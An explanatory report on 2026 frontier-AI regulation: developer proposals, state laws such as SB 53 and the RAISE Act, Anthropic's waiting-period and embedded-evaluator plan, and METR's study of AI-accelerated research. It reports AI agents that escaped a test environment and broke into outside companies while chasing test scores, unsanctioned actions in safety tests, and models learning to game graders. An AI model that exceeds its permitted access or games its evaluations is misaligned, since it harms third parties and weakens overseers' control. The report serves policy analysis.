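# AI developers' calls for government regulation of frontier AI, and the case for an international agreement on superintelligence

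## What developers and lawmakers are asking for

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws on the most capable AI systems and the few companies able to build them. In 2026 these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked governments for binding rules on their own work. Over the same months, members of the British, American and Canadian legislatures went further and proposed a ban on building AI far more capable than people. They hope an international agreement will extend the ban to every country.

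Both the companies and the legislators fear that AI systems may become too capable for anyone to control. The developers want to keep building under rules that also bind their competitors, while others want governments to ban superintelligence itself. New limits also face opposition. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed Anthropic's latest plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that giant firms can afford but startups cannot.

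### How a company trains and releases a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability so far. The models discussed here are mostly large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the network text from the web, books and computer code and has it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned a great deal about language, facts and programming.

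A pretrained network continues text well but follows instructions badly, so the developer trains it further. Staff show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever produced high scores. This stage does much to turn a language model into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A known hazard is that a model can learn to get high scores without doing the work.

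Laws usually define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model that uses one trillion weights per token and trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations, the compute threshold in the main American laws. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 25,000 of them would need nearly four months. In New York, the total also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

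Before release, the company tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and adds safeguards. Most leading developers then keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone copy and alter the model and makes it impossible to recall. In either case, the company's own staff may use the model for weeks or months before the public sees it, and may already be using it to help develop its successor.

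### Superintelligence, and AI that builds AI

Superintelligence (ASI) usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, but some legislators define it by its effects. According to Mondaq (2026), the bill now before the British Parliament covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the authorities of the state. A system might therefore meet only one of these definitions.

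Many researchers expect superintelligence to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Developers already use models to write code, run experiments, produce training examples and grade the output of other models, though people still take part, so the loop is not fully automated. The argument for alarm is that the gains could compound. If one generation of models takes 12 months to build and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, five generations take about 33 months instead of 60. The argument against it is that some steps are hard to speed up. If chips and the length of a training run mean that each generation takes at least four months, the acceleration stops once development time falls to that limit.

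It is hard for an outsider to judge how much AI is speeding up its own development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing part in building the next generation. He was describing his own industry, and he was also making a policy proposal.

Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, while training continues. A pause would stop development for a time, and a prohibition would legally ban the development of superintelligence but not of AI in general. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

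### Four kinds of instrument

On 29 September 2026, the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves. They face no legal penalty for breaking it. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, the government asks companies to hand over models for assessment before full release, but companies are free to decline. Companies can make voluntary commitments quickly, but they can also drop them quickly when under pressure from a rival.

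A national law binds every developer within a country's jurisdiction, including those that would never have complied voluntarily, and courts can enforce it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the United States House of Representatives, would be such a law if Congress passed it. Meanwhile, some American states have passed their own laws. A national law does little about foreign developers that do no business in the country.

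Treaties bind governments, each of which then needs domestic law to bind its companies. A regulatory treaty permits an activity within limits. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and both kept testing below that limit. No equivalent treaty exists for AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit models' capabilities. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowing of frontier development when needed, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

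Some treaties ban an activity entirely. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, prohibits its parties from ever developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but still lets them study disease. Campaigners against superintelligence want a similar agreement that would outlaw only that kind of AI and keep ordinary uses legal.

### How the developers came to ask for rules

Developers had made similar requests before 2026. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a subcommittee of the United States Senate that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licences if necessary. He also asked for independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post,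 *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, for AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. The new body would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate each year. They argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might require something like a global surveillance regime.

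Congress enacted none of this. In retrospect, Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so safety researchers had little to study. He thinks today's models are worth studying.

Events in July 2026 changed the politics. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were apparently trying to get a higher score on the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. The details it released suggest that the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding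 with an evaluation partner and did not deliberately try to escape. Amodei acknowledges that the OpenAI incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worries about what a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies would do. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Trump said he was weighing "controls" but did not want to restrict developers from building new products.

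On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It argues that the automation of AI research, which the companies believe may be close, could push capability beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that society may then need to buy time. But no company or country can easily slow down alone, because its competitors would move ahead, and the means of slowing everyone together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the United States government to support international work on the technical means and institutions with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI does much of the research itself. They asked for the ability to slow down, but named no date or capability at which anyone should use it. This makes the letter easier to sign than a call for a slowdown would have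 been, and weaker evidence that its signatories want one now.

The letter opened with 1,134 names, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and had 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed. Fortune (2026) also listed Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Financial Express collected comments that some signatories added. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence Inc., wrote that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government became involved.

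These people signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers. OpenAI commented as a company, in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It said that AI might someday speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI thus supported the letter's premise without saying when pacing might be needed.

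On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps: embedding outside evaluators in every frontier company, coordinating among developers in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. On 30 November he asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments and audits and let the government block training or release. The same day Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold.

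### The law that already binds developers

By then, some of what the companies were requesting had become law. California was the first American state to legislate. Its SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York uses the same definition in the final version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that Illinois differs by adding outside audits. The European Union's AI Act is older and broader than any of these state laws.

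| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data; for systemic risk also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, European Commission enforcement since August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
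| California SB 53 | Frontier developers above 10²⁶ operations; chiefly those with revenue over $500 million | Public safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | Since January 2026 | Davis Wright Tremaine; The Paypers |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register and publish a safety framework | From 1 January 2027 | National Law Review |
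| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | Similar to California's, with independent audits of compliance | From the start of 2027 | The Paypers |

New York's law, like California's, covers what developers do before releasing a model. Every quarter, a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, which includes using AI to build AI. The 72-hour reporting period starts once the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical incident occurred, so it may have to report before its investigation ends. If the incident carries an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another competent authority.

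The state penalties are modest compared with the European Union's. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The California and New York laws require developers to write down their precautions, follow them and report what goes wrong, but they don't let officials restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or limit how capable one may become.

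New York has spent the autumn preparing to enforce its version, the RAISE Act. Its new oversight office opened a registration portal on 10 November, Infobae reported in *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

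The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Keith (2026) noted on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. No federal statute yet overrides state AI laws, but an executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force whose sole job is to challenge them in court. The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state law on the same subject. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, and in its original form it would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

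The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take over in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns the bill's preemption clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were longer. By the end of November Trahan had not released the full text.

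## Anthropic's proposal: audits, waiting periods and a power to block models

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in three essays in 2026, asking for more each time. In June he wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models and the government to keep dangerous ones off the market. In September he argued that the industry also had to slow down. On 30 November he named five elements a federal law should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He calls the list an early outline.

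### Why Anthropic stopped asking only for disclosure

Until this year Anthropic mainly backed transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have missed the worst ones. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Staff following a fixed list of requirements could spend 95% of their compliance effort on items that mattered little, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. Anthropic can rewrite its policy when that happens, but a legislature may need years to amend a statute.

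Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview ended the uncertainty, at least about hacking. Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He now wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft designs. He says the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but in June he thought it was too early to write them.

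The September essay is more urgent. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July incident but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use it for alignment, the work of getting models to act as their developers intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways he would use the time, such as longer testing and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. These timescales are his own judgement and depend heavily on how fast AI is improving.

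### Risk assessments and outside tests

The first of the five principles would require every frontier developer to assess the risks before each frontier training run and to disclose serious incidents. These details come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that summarises the November plan at length. An assessment before training could stop a company from creating a dangerous model, whereas a check before release may come after staff have used the model for months. But assessors cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they have to predict its abilities from earlier models and the planned training.

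Anthropic says it already assesses its more powerful training runs this way. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, signs off on each assessment. Amodei wants the law to require independent audits as well.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, supports the idea but doubts that it would restrain an unwilling company. He asks who would audit the assessments and who would decide whether they were good enough. He thinks a developer could write a report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. He accuses Anthropic itself of keeping two sets of rules, one to satisfy California's SB 53 and another that it really uses.

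There is some evidence that a company's published assessment can mislead without an outside check. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could compare the two only because Anthropic chose to let it see the private version, and Amodei's proposed law would remove that choice.

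The second principle requires tests by the government or a licensed third party, with a power to block models that fail. Amodei described in June how this might work. Any model above a compute threshold would go to a qualified outside tester, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would examine four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the government judged from the results that the risk was unacceptable, it could block the model's release or reverse a release that had already happened.

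The June essay gives no measure of what makes a risk "unacceptable", and test results alone rarely settle that. Freedom Bunker reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests in late July and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8% of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. A regulator would have to decide whether an 8% rate was too high, and whether the rate mattered more than what the model did in each case.

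If developers could choose and pay private testers, lenient testers would win more business, so the system would depend on how closely the government supervised the testers. Mowshowitz objects that the major companies already test their models and already use third parties, and he wants Anthropic to explain what would force companies to act on the results.

Officials could abuse a power to block models. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's November essay has pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who would hold this power. In June Amodei did ask for the power to cover only the four named risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he did not say what the protection would be.

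### Evaluators inside the company

Tests of a finished model reveal little about how the company trained it or whether staff followed their own rules. Amodei's third principle would therefore place outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company trains, secures and deploys its models as it claims, and would report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. The rest of his plan also depends on them, since a promise to slow down is worth little unless outsiders can check that the company has kept it.

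Anthropic committed to this step in September without waiting for a law, and OpenAI then made a similar commitment. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

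Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.

Anthropic says evaluators should own no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. The developers also choose who evaluates them. Reuters found in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, although a person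 familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. A law that let a public body appoint the evaluators would reduce this dependence.

The number of evaluators may matter as much as their access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says a team of six amounts to a pilot. He points out that big banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Krell sells security services, but his point about team size is hard to dispute for a company with thousands of staff.

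Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. METR's account of a separate project at Anthropic, a study of how AI is speeding up the company's research, partly supports his view. METR's researchers got most of the data they asked for and praised the access as unprecedented, but they had to publish the study without most of the evidence they had found most informative.

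### The waiting period

Amodei's fourth principle is that Congress should make each developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and let a qualified agency extend the wait. The developer could use that time to test the model's safety and improve security, The National reports. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Its stated aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with no human involved. He calls that "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company and says today's AI cannot do it but may be able to soon.

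Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period, according to Freedom Bunker. When the company finishes training a model more capable than any before it, it waits 14 days before letting that model help develop later ones. The wait does not apply to safety work.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer takes *T* days to build each generation with the help of the previous one, then waits *W* days before using the new model in its research. The developer completes 365 / (*T* + *W*) generations a year. The table shows this number for two building times and for the extreme case in which building takes no time.

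| Wait | Generations a year if each takes 60 days to build | If each takes 30 days | If building is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 12.2 | No limit |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

If each generation takes 60 days to build, Anthropic's own rule removes about one generation in five, while the proposed law removes half or more. The wait also matters more as AI gets faster. If the building time halves to 30 days, a developer with no wait goes from 6 generations a year to 12. A developer with a 60-day wait goes from 3 to about 4, and no further improvement could take it past 6.

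The example assumes that each generation depends on the one before, never overlaps with it and takes equally long, but actual development is less orderly. Anthropic's prospectus for its November stock market listing describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models whose training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Older models could continue the research during a wait, so progress would slow by less than in the table. A company might also make each generation a bigger jump in response. The rule would then reduce the number of generations without slowing capability growth much, and each new model would be less familiar to the people studying it.

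Freedom Bunker notes that the wait would be a large share of a typical lead, since Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a rule that bound all of them would leave their order mostly unchanged, because a company three months ahead would start and finish its wait three months earlier. Developers not covered by the law would gain, which is why Amodei pairs the proposal with tighter controls on chip exports to China.

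### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

The case for a waiting period is stronger if AI is already accelerating its own development. Until this autumn, the public had little evidence on this beyond the developers' own figures. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but more code does not necessarily mean better models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found the conclusion inadequately supported. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people judge their own productivity poorly in such surveys.

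METR then made its own measurement. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews, which did not cover particularly sensitive topics. The full report was about 100 pages long.

The public version, released on 5 November, concludes that the company's models are now getting better at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen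 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain overall than that interval implies, and would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that the figure is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the rate of progress has doubled, a simple reading is that AI supplies about 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and that without it Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate. METR is more confident that training compute did not cause the change, because it says the growth of compute did not accelerate.

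Staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Even an accurate answer would not mean that the company moved 12 times as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job gets done only about twice as fast. People still direct most of the research, and METR heard that AI speeds it up mainly as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a bigger part.

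The redactions make all this hard to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that Anthropic "redacted a lot". He says that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is consistent with Amodei's wish to slow the industry down, but both reasons protect Anthropic's position. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team disagreed on some points.

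METR also explains how it could be wrong, in a summary that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It may have overestimated the doubling if the index favours tasks that are easy to verify, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may have underestimated the doubling if recent growth rates are still climbing. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about that either, because its view changed several times as it received more data.

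Some of METR's readers were alarmed. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had probably met it.

Others, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, thought the evidence too thin. Sceptics complained that it lacked rigour, largely because of the redactions, or thought that Anthropic's progress came from spending on compute, which was growing even faster. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of the objection about compute, because companies also use enormous amounts of inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models,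 and AI research assistants depend on it. If the speed-up needs ever more chips to run those assistants, money and hardware may limit it.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, made that point about inference compute in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, writing in a personal capacity. He thinks people in the debate confuse two processes. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

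Ball reads the METR study as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. Models seem to improve fastest on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that the people specifying them are usually human researchers working towards goals set by human managers. He supports laws that would keep people in real control of AI development, and he favours embedded evaluators, incident reports and safety audits. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because the same abilities that could cause harm also produce new materials and medicines.

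He published this before Amodei proposed the 60 to 90 day wait, but it bears directly on that proposal. Amodei wants to prevent strong recursion, and his rule does so by restricting weak recursion. A new model could not help with ordinary research during the wait, even if people checked everything it did. Amodei argues that people need time to study a model before relying on it to shape the next one. This is persuasive if the shift from weak to strong recursion could be quick and hard to notice. If the shift would be slow and obvious, requiring human control would prevent strong recursion with less disruption to research.

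Ball also argues that safety depends on AI, since developers use models to monitor other models, strengthen security and do alignment research. Anthropic's exemption for safety work answers much of this objection. But the exemption also creates a loophole because, as Ball points out, alignment and interpretability research can improve a model's capabilities. An evaluator would need to see the research to tell whether a company was abusing the exemption.

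### Pacing, state law and liability

A waiting period limits only the gains that come from using new models in research. The fifth principle, pacing, covers the overall rate of progress, including gains from more chips or better human ideas. In September Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Outside evaluators would confirm that each company had taken enough time to make its models safe. He acknowledged that some agreements among companies would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Because legislation is slow, he wants companies to start on voluntary standards in the meantime.

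Anthropic offers its own conduct as a demonstration. It has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. It has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, and moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment and security. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Unlike this one-time delay, a legal waiting period would apply to every generation of models.

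Critics on social media suggested that Anthropic had missed a deadline and was presenting the delay as restraint. Amodei denies that any safety or security incident caused the delay. The company's prospectus had already disclosed in late October that it was postponing the release by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The decision therefore came well before the essay, but outsiders cannot tell what the schedule would otherwise have been. Anthropic continued to release models after September's essay, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, before the current hold. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC that the company had asked for "pacing, not pausing".

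Amodei does not want a federal law to replace the state laws or the courts. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says a federal bill should mainly set a floor, and states should be free to go further "in most areas". This is close to Lori Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act, though "most" leaves room for some preemption. Mowshowitz would allow preemption on matters such as deepfakes and content labelling, but at most very narrow preemption on frontier safety.

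Amodei also wants to preserve tort liability, which lets people sue for harm caused by someone's carelessness. A company that failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the damage, in proportion to its fault, even if it had complied with every AI regulation. But he rejects the view that liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees, because it does not give companies the right incentives. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the largest disasters.

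## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft propose

OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree with Anthropic that outsiders should test frontier models before release, but they disagree about what should happen when a model does badly on those tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three chief executives' plans in July. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block models from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body whose tests would be voluntary at first. Altman wanted an international forum that would use access to frontier models to get countries and companies to follow its rules. OpenAI has since asked for mandatory national rules, and for limits on superintelligence, without saying who should be able to stop a developer.

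### OpenAI's requests to Congress

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published on 3 June 2026, proposes a federal law based on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The law would require developers to assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, accept independent audits, report incidents and protect their model weights from theft. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models.

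CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but it could only recommend changes. Its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", according to a sentence thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A company could therefore get an alarming result and release the model anyway. thezvi doubts this would happen, because after a bad enough result national security officials would step in, whether or not the law required it, and the companies would cooperate.

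The government intervened that month without an agreed procedure. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. So even if a law leaves out a blocking power, officials may still block models, without published criteria or a deadline.

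In return for these federal duties, OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks. thezvi calls the blueprint a serious starting point but worries about this exchange. Fines of a million dollars would not restrain companies of this size, and an administration might enforce the law selectively or not at all. If Congress then never returned to the subject, the states would have lost their power to regulate these risks in exchange for little more than transparency.

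OpenAI calls its approach to the states "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that together become a national standard Congress can adopt. In July its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), warned states in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* against adding much to the requirements their laws share. He thought highly technical reviews were better left to federal experts.

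Lehane was more accommodating on 9 September, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he argued that AI-accelerated development demanded "more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned in December (Lehane, 2026). He asked for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He wrote that full recursive self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

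OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, including some it had previously lobbied against, as NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports. One of them, SB 813, lets California designate qualified independent assessors of AI risk. Lehane still preferred such assessments to be federal but no longer wanted the state to wait. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a bill on standards for AI auditors on the same day. The other two bills OpenAI endorsed covered chatbots used by children and the screening of orders for synthetic genes.

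Lehane did not withdraw the request for preemption. He wrote that states should keep legislating until Congress acts, and that harmonising their laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". But he did not say whether states could still go further than a federal law, as Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act would allow.

### Which models and incidents would the law cover?

OpenAI wants a developer's legal duties to depend on what its model can do, whereas California and New York go by compute and revenue. Infobae's *Algo más que compromisos voluntarios* (2026) explains that a capability test would cover a firm with a dangerous model even if its revenue or staff were small. The drawback is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies, while a developer can calculate compute before training starts.

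Lehane also says the rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. For now, the companies building the most capable models are all well-resourced, because those models are very expensive to train. If training gets much cheaper, a startup could build a model with dangerous abilities, and Congress would have to decide whether to regulate developers based on their resources or their models' abilities.

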